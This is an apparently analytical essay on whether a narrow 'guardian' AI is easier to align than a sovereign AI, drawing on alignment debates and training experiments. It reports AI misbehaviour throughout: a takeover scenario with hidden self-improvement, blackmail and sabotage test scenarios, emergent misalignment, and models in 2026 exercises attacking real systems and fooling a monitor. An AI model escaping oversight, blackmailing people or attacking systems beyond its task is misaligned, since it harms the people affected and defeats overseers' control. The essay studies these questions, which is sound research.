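Noticing this is a large job, but it takks more knowledge of engineering than of values. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which someone tells an AI to hide, set up robotic factories that copy themselves, underground if necessary, and improve itself there until it can take over. A guardian therefore has to look into mines and warehouses as well as the well-known data centres, and the more places it looks, the more it sees of people's private lives. It might have to decide, for example, whether to read an engineer's messages to her sister to find out why she changed jobs. Its makers could settle that in advance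 by letting it count chips and measure power but not read private messages, if they accept that it will miss some projects. A comment on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* adds that keeping other AIs from taking control for the foreseeable future may be much easier than controlling the world forever.

The guardian then has to decide whether the company is building a superintelligence. The company's AI is far better at chemistry than any chemist, writes most of its own training code and is ordinary at everything else, so the word "superintelligence" doesn't decide the question, but the purpose of the ban might. If the makers feared an AI that could overpower everyone, the guardian should ask whether this one could soon do that. It has much less to learn about what a few people feared than about human ethics. But it also has to care about the ban's purpose. If it only wants to prevent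 violations of its rule, it can interpret "superintelligence" so narrowly that nothing ever counts as a violation.

Next the guardian has to predict what the company will do if someone tells it to stop. The founder may want money, fame, or a cure for the infection that killed her father, and she would respond differently in each case. To predict her response, the guardian needs to understand human motives in detail, but it doesn't have to share them.

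A guardian also has to predict how everyone else will react. Critch warns in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a laboratory planning to burn all the world's GPUs would frighten other laboratories into racing to carry out their own version first. Its staff would have to be willing to violate property laws and borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might steal the AI to pursue a different idea of the greater good. A guardian's makers face the same risks of a race and of theft before launch. After launch, if the guardian raids one company harshly, others may decide that hiding is safer than asking permission.

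A guardian could do nearly all of this without caring about anyone, but then it has to choose a method. It might show the founder evidence that her system is dangerous, secretly corrupt the training run so that it fails, or send robots to seize the building. The knowledge that helps it persuade her would also help it blackmail her. If she is hiding a drinking problem from her board, threatening to reveal it would be quick, easy and nonviolent. A guardian that understood people less well would be worse at blackmail and safer in this respect, so the better a guardian understands people, the more important it is that it cares about them.

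Shutting the company down also affects people who have nothing to do with the project. Suppose 400 patients are taking the company's experimental antibiotic, and the computers that monitor their doses are in the same building. The guardian has to know how badly an interruption would hurt them and treat that as a reason to wait a day or bring in other computers. It might do so because it cares about the patients or because its makers forbade it to interrupt medical treatment, but a rule like that can substitute for caring only when the makers foresaw the harm.

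### Asking the machine to do what its makers intend

The makers could try to cover everything else by telling the machine to follow their intentions. In a discussion of Wei Dai's comparison of plans for safe AI, one participant imagined telling an AI to give its users the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, disrupt the current world order as little as possible, and interpret all of this as they intend. The first two parts of this command amount to the one-rule guardian's goal, and the third has to supply whatever they leave out.

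Much of the doubt in that discussion was about the users. A team that had shut down its rivals would hold an extremely powerful AI that takes orders, in a world it had just destabilised, and governments would want to take control of the AI. The participant who proposed the command was picturing highly competent, safety-conscious users. Someone replied that such users would be less likely to judge badly, but the outcome would still depend just as much on their judgement. Dai rates that dependence as low for a sovereign and high for an AI that carries out a single decisive task, but also rates the sovereign as harder to make safe.

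Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai expects people's values to fail in similar ways. Even an AI that sincerely tried to help could give people power faster than they mature morally, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

This could happen with a guardian that explains each closure to a review board and learns over the years which explanations the board accepts. It never lies, but the board's idea of a reasonable closure drifts towards whatever the guardian finds easiest to justify. The guardian would still be doing what the board intended, but those intentions would no longer be a safeguard because the guardian had shaped them.

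### A thousand mistakes a year

Even a guardian that knew exactly what its makers intended would make mistakes about the facts. Suppose people start a million large computing projects a year, and ten of them would produce a forbidden superintelligence. The guardian detects 99 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly suspects only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each year, then:

dangerous projects stopped = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

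harmless projects stopped = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in a hundred is correct, even though the detector is very accurate, because harmless projects outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one.

How gently the guardian intervenes therefore matters as much as the rule it enforces. If it enforces the rule with inspections that each delay a project by a day, its mistakes delay a thousand projects a year by a day each. If it enforces the same rule with raids that kill a bystander one time in ten, its mistaken raids kill about a hundred people a year, or 20,000 over Goertzel's two centuries.

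The guardian could do better by inspecting first and using force only if a second check confirms the suspicion. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently, the guardian wrongly uses force against about one harmless project a year instead of a thousand, and still stops 9.8 of the ten dangerous ones. But the errors may not be independent, because a company that hides its work from competitors will look suspicious both times. An inspection also warns anyone who has something to hide, and a project a week from completion might finish before the second check.

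The missed projects are a more serious problem. At 99 per cent detection, the guardian misses one dangerous project every ten years on average, and a single miss could be fatal. To keep the chance of any miss in two hundred years below 1 per cent, it could overlook no more than about one dangerous project in 200,000. It could achieve this by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then stop far more harmless projects. Suppose it gives each project a suspicion score, and the scores of harmless and dangerous projects follow two bell curves of equal width. With the accuracy assumed above, lowering the score at which it acts far enough to meet this target would make it stop about 160,000 harmless projects a year.

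A guardian that cared about human life might choose a harsher method over a gentler one. If a missed project would kill all eight billion people, a 1 per cent chance that an alarm is correct amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Suppose the chance that a dangerous project escapes is 0.1 percentage points higher after an inspection than after a raid. Choosing the inspection then adds about 80,000 expected deaths, while the raid causes 0.1 expected deaths, so a guardian that only counted lives would raid every time.

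Most people would also want the guardian to consider other things, such as what it is like to live in a world where robots raid a thousand innocent companies a year. This supports the critics, because caring about one very important part of human values isn't enough to make the guardian tolerable. Its makers could forbid it to use force in response to a single alarm, but they would have to accept the resulting extra risk of extinction and build a guardian that accepts it too.

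### Knowing without caring

A guardian that knew exactly how people felt about the raids might carry them out anyway. Bensinger summarized this problem in 2013 as "The genie knows, but doesn't care." He was answering people who thought a superintelligence could not disastrously misread an instruction such as "be friendly", because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what they meant.

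His answer depends on the order of events. Programmers have to give the AI a goal while it is still fairly simple and before they fully understand their own values. By the time the AI can work out what they meant, it already has a goal and uses its new understanding to pursue that goal. The programmers could tell the early AI to replace its goal with a better one once it understands more, but they would have to specify "better" in terms it can already act on.

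Bensinger also thought that an AI should come to understand human values more easily than to care about them. If an AI has a false belief about the world, its plans go wrong and it can correct the belief, but nothing similar corrects a bad goal. For example, a guardian that miscounts the chips in a warehouse will sooner or later discover the error, but if it sees nothing wrong with breaking into homes, successful break-ins will give it no reason to change its mind.

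Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that getting human values into a form people can use is a separate problem from making an AI understand them or care about them. An AI that understands values might lie about them or stay silent. The usable form would be a function that anyone can consult and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett says earlier writers on alignment expected this to be hard and told stories like the one in *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave sensible answers to moral questions and generally did what people meant. Barnett concluded that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as an adequate statement of human values. He did not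 claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, and he was unsure how hard it is to make an AI care.

If Barnett is right, the guardian's makers may not have to define "disturbed" themselves, since the guardian can ask a language model whether people would mind. But a sovereign's makers could ask the same model what people want. Both designs would then be easier to specify, so the guardian's short goal would be less of an advantage.

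Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of values matters because the makers have to get all of it into the AI's goals, which is harder and more dangerous than getting in a single bit of information. Another participant suggested that the message could now be very short, because a few lines of code can direct an AI to ask GPT what's good.

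A critic answered that a few lines of code can also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picks up, and that nobody thinks this makes alignment much easier. Barnett's defenders pointed out that a person on the telephone is slower than the AI and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model built into the AI could draw on everything it knows about the situation. That is a good answer to the comparison, but it concerns the quality of the advice and doesn't explain how to make the AI follow it.

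Soares thought that being able to answer ethical dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough to identify goals that stay good when a superintelligence pursues them as hard as it can. For instance, the machine might find outcomes that people would rate highly only because they look better than they are. But he also said that choosing what to aim for is not all that hard if the makers can do it indirectly, by pointing the AI at what careful people would conclude.

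Part of the disagreement is over what "human values" means. One commenter observed that Barnett meant what people tell you when you ask them, while MIRI's researchers meant something like the output of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). A guardian mostly needs the first kind, much as the rescuer in Carlsmith's example needs to know only what the actual Bob would say, while a sovereign that pursues CEV needs the second. Barnett agreed that full Friendly AI would require values at the level of CEV, but thought GPT-4 was substantial progress on the more modest problem of task-directed AI. On this view, the success of language models helps more with aligning a guardian than with aligning a sovereign.

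Yudkowsky said that the concepts he would want a superintelligence to value, such as corrigibility, low impact and soft optimisation (not pushing a goal as hard as possible), are missing from the training data because humans do not have those values. Someone objected that people write about these ideas, so a model can learn them. Both may be right, since a model can learn from essays what low impact means without seeing many examples of people who live by it. A guardian's central duty is to hold overwhelming power and use very little of it, and the written record contains hardly any examples of people doing that, though it contains many of people being kind or fair.

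Several participants in the discussion of Barnett's essay disputed the distinction between predicting preferences and having them. One asked how anyone knows that a language model doesn't have the preferences it predicts. Another thought that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the hard part is making powerful AIs keep caring in unfamiliar situations and under much stronger pressure to get results, without also caring about anything that conflicts with those preferences. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could make models that nobody can trick into misbehaving, even without extra filters. Experiments on trained models can test some of these claims.

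### Whether caution needs a model of people

In a 2015 exchange on Arbital, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how much an AI has to know about people to avoid harming them. Christiano thought it unlikely that anyone could write an instruction like "do no harm" without requiring the AI to predict what its user would call a harm. Yudkowsky defended his example of a hypothetical burrito-making AI that would try to avoid affecting things needlessly. Such an AI would avoid many harmless effects and ask many needless questions, but these errors would do little damage.

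Christiano defended his view with a thought experiment. He imagined a genie that is safe as long as people answer its questions, and a copy that usually predicts their answers and asks them only occasionally. He claimed that the copy would cause a catastrophe only if it predicted badly or if the original genie would have caused one too. Barring exceptional circumstances, he expected the copy to foresee that he would never give an instruction that predictably leads to his death. He thought even a very weak model of people would be enough to avoid most of the really bad failures, and that the remaining errors would look like ordinary mistakes. He also thought that having to consult people about every longer-term decision would soon make a genie impractical.

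Yudkowsky (2015) mostly agreed, provided that the predictions were accurate and not just reasonable given what the machine had seen. He doubted that they would be accurate at the most critical moments. In his example, a person can see inside ten barrels and the machine cannot. The first nine hold red balls, so the machine predicts that the person will say "red" about the tenth, which holds white ones. The mistake seems absurd to the person, but the machine could not have known that the tenth barrel was different. A guardian might similarly watch its reviewers approve closing nine secretive laboratories, then close a tenth whose owners are hiding from a dictator.

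Small errors can also add up. Yudkowsky imagined a person who would say something important in at least one of every hundred rounds of commands. In any single round, the best prediction is that the person won't say it, so a machine that always acts on the most likely answer never acts on it. Similarly, if a guardian raises a thousand alarms a year and its reviewers would stop one raid in a hundred, a guardian that always predicts approval would carry out about ten raids a year that they would have stopped. Yudkowsky compared building a safe superintelligence to building a space shuttle that explodes if one rubber seal is at the wrong temperature. He suspected that Christiano didn't share his sense that minor flaws add up to disaster.

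Yudkowsky and Christiano were discussing an AI that serves a user. Yudkowsky's advice to "avoid affecting things needlessly" is harder for a guardian to follow. If the drug company's founder ignores a warning, a raid and a delay could both have enormous effects, so the advice doesn't help the guardian choose between them. The guardian has to predict which one people would object to more, as Christiano said it would. But if he was also right about weak models of people, it needs little insight to avoid the worst choices, such as killing the patients.

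### If the guardian can follow intentions, why stop at a guardian?

If the makers can get a guardian to apply its rule as they meant it, the same method should work for other instructions. They could then tell the machine to do what is good for humanity, as they mean it, and have a sovereign. If they can't, the guardian will follow the wording of its rule, which has many disastrous readings. A guardian therefore seems either unnecessary or unsafe. Bensinger made a similar point in 2013, when he wrote that code which reliably made an AI care about its programmer's true intentions would already solve the problem of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky told Christiano much the same about any design that does useful, world-changing things and kills people only through factual mistakes.

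This dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a method for following people's intentions works only where they have intentions. The makers of a guardian can decide whether it may interrupt a drug trial, and they can vote if they disagree. But hardly anyone has intentions about whether human minds should merge or how much of the galaxy to leave untouched. A sovereign would have no intentions to follow on such questions, so it would need some way of extending its makers' wishes, such as CEV.

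A guardian can also tolerate more errors in its model of what people intend, because it doesn't need to search for the best plan. Suppose one plan in a billion is a catastrophe that the model rates as excellent. A sovereign that searches a trillion plans for the highest-rated one will find about a thousand of these, and may well choose one. A guardian that considers five ordinary ways of closing a laboratory and takes the first acceptable one will almost certainly encounter none.

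But people who want to build a forbidden superintelligence can search too. They can submit thousands of slightly different projects, see which ones the guardian allows, and use AI to look for patterns. If the guardian misunderstands what its makers meant by "superintelligence", these people have a strong incentive to find the mistake. The guardian can limit its own search, but it can't limit theirs without controlling far more of what people do.

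## What trained models show about rules and values

People who probe a guardian for gaps in its rule could also exploit any situation where it understands the rule but fails to follow it. Supporters of the guardian expect such failures to be rarer than with a sovereign, because a guardian's makers have less to teach it. This can't be tested directly, since nobody has trained a superintelligence. But developers already train language models both to obey particular rules and to act on something like values, and several experiments show how well each kind of training works.

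### Twenty rules against one principle

In an early comparison at Anthropic, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote two short "constitutions", or lists of principles for training a model (*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*). One had twenty specific rules, four against each of five traits: a stated desire for power, a stated desire for self-preservation, a stated desire to copy itself, a taste for risk, and insistence on an identity of its own. The other had nine wordings of a single idea, that an AI should do what is best for humanity.

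The researchers turned each constitution into training data by having a language model answer many questions twice. Another model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle drawn at random from the constitution. The researchers then used these choices to train a preference model to score answers. In the best-controlled comparison, the judging model compared the same pairs of answers under both constitutions, so only the principles differed.

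Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless answer and a risky one. The specific rules did slightly better on average. The general principle did poorly only on insistence on an identity, where the model using it picked the harmless answer nearly 60 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing. The researchers suspected that this trait has little obvious connection with the good of humanity.

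The general principle did better than the specific rules on ordinary harmful answers, such as abuse or illegal advice, which those rules did not mention. A version trained on a wider range of questions also beat a preference model trained on human judgements of harm. The general principle worked well only in the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, while models with 52 billion could apply some of the specific rules reasonably well. If that pattern holds, specific rules have their greatest advantage in weak models and would have less of one in a guardian, which would be more capable.

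Kundu and colleagues then used the general principle to train a chat assistant. When they also trained it to be helpful, people who talked to it found it nearly as harmless as an assistant trained with Anthropic's usual, longer constitution. It also expressed much less desire for power or survival. But it tended to answer "no" when asked in tests whether it would say a given statement, even that a country should welcome immigrants. Such tests can't distinguish an assistant with good preferences from one that avoids stating any.

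All these results concern what models say in conversation. Kundu and colleagues warn that removing the outward signs of a trait may not make a system safer, particularly once the system can tell its stated objectives from its hidden ones. They also see a potentially huge problem with the general principle because it lets the AI decide what "good for humanity" means. The AI's answer will depend on the culture, language and period of the text it learned from. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before anyone uses the system. This bias is a flaw in a chat assistant, but it would be more serious in a sovereign, which would apply it to everyone's future.

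The one-rule guardian must stop anyone from building another superintelligence and must disturb nothing else. The ban resembles the twenty specific rules, while the restraint resembles the general principle because it has to cover harms that nobody listed. On this evidence, the makers might do best to teach the ban through specific rules and the restraint through a broad principle, although they chose a guardian partly to avoid relying on broad principles.

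*C3AI* (2025) sorted 185 principles into positive ones, which tell a model what to do, and negative ones, which tell it what to avoid. People's preferences agreed better with the positive principles, but trained models followed the negative ones more reliably. This modestly supports the view that a guardian is easier to align, since most of its rules are negative. But a chatbot can obey almost any prohibition by declining to answer, whereas a guardian that declines to act lets a rival superintelligence appear.

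### How narrow training spreads

The idea that narrow rules are easier to instil assumes that a developer can teach a model one thing without changing the rest of its behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, gives a counterexample. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. None of the examples concerned ethics or the future of AI. When they then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were badly misaligned. It said, for example, that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o never answered these questions in that way.

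Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user requested it for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone does not explain the broad misalignment seen with the first set of examples. The most likely explanation is that the first set fits an assistant that is willing to harm its users, and training moved the model towards that character in general.

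In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in very small models. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found it in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. When they asked the model to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

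These results suggest that a trained network doesn't keep its rules separate from its values. This matters for a guardian because its makers would have to train it on many examples of force, such as seizing computers, entering buildings and acting against people who say no. The network might learn from these examples when to enforce the ban, or it might learn that it is the kind of system that overrides people. The second lesson would undermine the instruction to leave everything else alone.

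The example of the security class suggests a remedy, which is to train the guardian on the reasons for each use of force as well as the act itself. It might then learn that it cut a laboratory's power because people would otherwise have died, and waited an hour to do so because a clinic was on the same line. But this training would teach the guardian to care about more than its rule, giving it some of the values that a short list was supposed to make unnecessary, though still far fewer than a sovereign needs.

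The effect also has limits. Most of the answers from Betley's model were normal, and misaligned answers were less common on a wider set of questions. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training on a few hundred examples of harmless conduct was enough to restore a misaligned model. That is reassuring for repairing a guardian in training, but if a few thousand examples can change a model's general character and a few hundred can change it back, a sovereign's good values may not survive later training.

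### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later compared training on good conduct with training on the reasons for it. The study worked mainly with older models, especially Claude Sonnet 4, and used three fictional situations that tempt an AI to do something seriously wrong. In one, the AI learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The others offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. The average rate of misbehaviour was 22 per cent before the extra training.

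They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations similar to the tests, kept only responses in which the AI behaved well, and trained the model on about 10,000 of these. Then they tried responses that reached the same decision but also discussed its ethics. Finally, they used conversations in which a person, not the AI, faces a dilemma and asks for advice. The amounts of training are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

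| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| Good conduct with reasons, larger set | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice matched the effect of nearly thirty times as much training on situations like those in the tests, even though the advice resembled the tests far less. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit Anthropic's guidelines better, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

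Kutasov and colleagues also audited the models' behaviour more broadly. Training on situations like the tests had improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on situations like the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than its successor, Opus 4.5. Such training can therefore make test results misleading, because it removes the misbehaviour the tests measure without removing much of the rest.

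Some training text somewhat improved models' behaviour without showing an AI model how to act in a test. It consisted of documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and stories about AIs that behave admirably. With a large enough set of this text, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

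This is the best evidence against the claim that narrow conduct is easier to teach than broad values. However, the comparison isn't quite between rules and values, because the most effective instruction for generating reasons told the AI to be honest, work within society's rules, argue openly against a rule it found unjust, and leave the final decision to humans. A model trained this way learns respect for rules as part of a broader character. A guardian's makers would want much of that character, but they would also have to teach the guardian when to overrule the humans it had learned to obey, which none of the tests involved.

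Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train a model directly on a narrow problem, such as one trick for getting round its safeguards. A guardian's supporters could say that enforcing one ban is also a narrow problem, but this reply works only if the makers can stage most of the situations in which the guardian would have to apply the ban. They can't stage a real attempt to overthrow it, or foresee every trick its opponents will try.

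Another experiment shows why examples of enforcement might not be enough. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI should behave before giving them examples of good conduct. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read first. Suppose two guardians train on the same thousand examples of closing laboratories, but one has learned that the closures protect people and the other that they protect the guardian's authority. They might behave identically until a laboratory's staff prove that their project is harmless and ask for their computers back, which the second guardian might refuse in order to protect its authority.

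The optimistic results have not held in every experiment. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in settings similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, models scored about the same whether they were trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs.

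These findings are compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues, who warn that other companies may not get the same results with different models and documents. Broad training can carry over to new situations, but developers can't yet rely on it. That is a bigger problem for a sovereign, which would have to make good decisions about unprecedented matters such as merged minds. A guardian would face fewer kinds of decision, though its opponents could choose some of the ones it faces.

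Good test scores also say little about rare failures. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in their tests of this kind, and they don't treat that as a guarantee. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, its makers can be 95 per cent confident only that

failure rate < about 3/n

If a guardian passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as three in a thousand. At a million decisions a year, that would be 3,000 failures a year. To show that it fails less than once a year, its makers would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to closely resemble the real decisions. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

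### The break-ins of 2026

"Don't attack real companies" is a very simple rule, yet in 2026 Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during four security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. According to Anthropic's first account, published in July, the models had reached the internet from exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. At the time, the company thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. On this view, the models had applied the right rule but wrongly believed they were in a simulation.

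In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew that explanation. The assessment found that the models had dismissed strong evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.

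Mythos 5 seems to have learned the relevant rule. At one point it noted that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and continued. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the model, they classified 79 per cent as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1 per cent as real.

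Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with changes. When the model saw stronger evidence that the internet was real just before it committed itself to publishing the software, the share of replays in which it said the internet was real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was real stopped it from using its original route in every replay. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of replays.

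Two other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target, and almost never checked this. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but this may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most replays.

A defender of explicit rules could point out that none of the instructions said which systems the models could attack. Anthropic tested what a reminder would have done by telling Mythos 5, shortly before a harmful step, to touch only the systems named in its task. If the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90 per cent of the time. After one further step of its own work, the figure was 55 per cent, and after three steps it was 40 per cent. Without a reminder it never stopped. So an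 explicit rule helped greatly at first, but the model's own momentum soon weakened it. (The test was a hard one, because the reminder came after the model had already begun to misbehave.)

Repeating a guardian's rules at every step doesn't help if the guardian misjudges whether a rule applies. Suppose it may not cut a hospital's power, but it wants to shut down a hidden laboratory on the same line. It could persuade itself that the hospital's backup generators are working and cut the line. This conclusion becomes more tempting the more important the task seems, and preventing human extinction would seem very important. A sovereign could deceive itself in the same way, for example about whether people are content, but it would have other goals to weigh against the one it was pursuing, which a guardian with a single aim might lack.

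People who supervise a guardian by reading its explanations could also be misled. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Other safeguards would have blocked it. The failure seems to be getting less common. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic found no single cause, but more alignment training reduced this kind of biased reasoning. Its researchers are unsure how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

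### What two developers chose

Developers have to choose between rules and values for the models they sell, and two have published their reasons. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has been organised around five values since October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

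OpenAI rejects the aim of building a sovereign. In March 2026, it wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to what OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. The models therefore follow a chain of command, which gives instructions from OpenAI, developers and users different degrees of authority.

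In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees the new version as still a set of principles and rules for action, with the same absolute limits. He regrets that it no longer tells the model to love humanity. The text he quotes warns against following instructions only literally, but also against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model may warn a user about to send an angry email that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. This rules out a small-scale version of something like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

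Two of the rules address problems a guardian would also have. One forbids the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the work. The same loophole lets a machine with an impact measure build a second machine to gather power. The other rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if it seems to be in a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. If Mythos 5 had reliably followed a rule like that, its doubts about the internet would not have mattered. But writing a rule down doesn't make a model follow it, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

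Anthropic relies more on character. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss its constitution for Claude, a document of about 20,000 words that describes the model's values and plays a direct role in its training. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, which hold however persuasive the argument for an exception seems. For most other matters, Anthropic explains what it wants and why, and asks Claude to use its judgement.

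One of its reasons resembles the lesson of Betley's experiment. Suppose a company trains a model always to recommend professional help when someone talks about their feelings, even when this doesn't help the person. Along with the rule, the model might learn that it is the kind of assistant that puts protecting itself ahead of the person it is talking to.

These documents are weaker evidence than experiments. They describe assistants that work for customers, and a company may prefer one with judgement because customers find it more useful. Still, neither developer thinks a short list of rules is enough, even for systems much weaker than a guardian. Both also keep some firm limits because they don't fully trust a model's judgement, which is a reason to be wary of a sovereign.

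A guardian's makers could copy Anthropic's approach and put a few absolute rules inside a broader character, but the guardian's most important rule would require it to act. The prohibitions in Claude's constitution restrict only what Claude itself does. Claude must never help with a biological weapons attack, but it isn't obliged to prevent one, so it can always obey every prohibition at once by refusing to act. A guardian would break its main rule if it did nothing while someone else built a superintelligence.

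## Which mistakes could be corrected

A guardian that can't fall back on doing nothing will act on any mistakes in its goal. Its makers will almost certainly leave some in, so it matters how much damage those mistakes do and whether anyone can correct them afterwards.

### A goal that is 95 per cent right

Bensinger thought that a rushed CEV that was only 95 per cent right would carry a far larger risk of mass suffering than an equally flawed limited AI, one that tries to change little and doesn't model its operators.

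*Hyperexistential separation* argues that an AI with a complete description of what people value also has a complete description of what they would most hate, because the two are opposite ends of the same scale. If a single error reversed the sign of its goal, the AI would try to create the worst possible world. Someone could also blackmail a correctly built AI by threatening to create that world. Most other badly chosen goals lead to everyone's death, which is less bad, because a machine that turns the universe into paperclips has no reason to keep people alive and suffering.

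The makers could rank something harmless as the worst possible outcome, such as a sheet of paper with a certain code on it, so that an AI whose goal was reversed would only fill the universe with paper. But the AI would realise that this line in its goal was the only reason anyone would make such paper, and would leave the line out of its successor's goal. *Hyperexistential separation* therefore recommends that an early AI never contain a full account of human values, and that its makers give death and everything worse than death the same label.

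Kosoy asked how a nearly correct CEV would cause mass suffering. She could imagine an AI that learns that people want some pain in their lives and badly misjudges the amount, or one that learns that people don't want to die and preserves them forever without any sensation. She thought neither was very likely. Bensinger answered that he had meant a small risk, and they agreed that even a small risk is terrifying. How much this risk counts against a sovereign depends on how bad such a world would be compared with extinction. A one-in-a-thousand chance of it is as bad as certain extinction if the world would be a thousand times as bad, but nearly negligible if it would be only twice as bad.

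Wentworth pointed out that "95 per cent right" can mean two different things. Suppose a sovereign scores twenty plans and carries out the one with the highest score. The best plan is worth 100. If every score is off by at most 5 points, the chosen plan is worth at least 90. Now suppose instead that nineteen scores are exact and one is badly wrong. If the sovereign gives the best plan a score of 0, it carries out the second-best plan, which may be nearly as good. But if it gives a score of 101 to a plan worth −1,000, it carries out that plan. Wentworth was worried about a single large error like this, especially when the sovereign rates something too highly.

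A guardian can also make both kinds of error. Setting its limit on computing power 5 per cent too low would inconvenience some companies. But if it counted the human brain as a computer that it must shut down, everyone would die, even if it classified nineteen other kinds of computer correctly. Bensinger thought a limited AI's alignment would probably be much more brittle than a sovereign's, because it depends on people choosing exactly the right tasks and procedures. He argues that the limited AI's failures are less likely to be worse than death, which could be true even if they are more frequent.

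### An AI that has to watch people

Bensinger compared a sovereign with an AI that barely thinks about people. But a guardian has to predict what people will do, and *Thoughts on Human Models* describes several dangers of that ability.

One danger of an AI that understands people is that they can no longer judge its work independently. If an AI that knows only about transport designs a city's transit system, and the design looks good to the officials who inspect it, it probably is good. An AI that also understands the officials may have found a design that only looks good to them. The same understanding makes it easier for a faulty AI to hide its intentions or manipulate people. A sufficiently detailed model of a frightened person might also be someone who can suffer, so an AI could do wrong just by predicting what people will do.

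These dangers come from what the AI knows, while Bensinger's worry about mass suffering is mainly about what its goal contains. A guardian can know that people dread torture more than death without its goal ranking the two. If an error reversed the one-rule guardian's ban, the guardian would build rival superintelligences, which would probably kill everyone. So the guardian can keep much of the advantage Bensinger described, even though it has to study people closely.

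A limited guardian may lose that advantage if its makers add protections for individuals. If they adopted Dalrymple's list, which scores how badly anyone crosses people's boundaries, and an error reversed the score, the guardian would have a reason to keep people alive so that it could injure them repeatedly. Giving death and torture the same label would reduce this danger, but a guardian that treated them as equally bad would have no reason to spare a dying hostage from torture.

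### Who may correct a guardian

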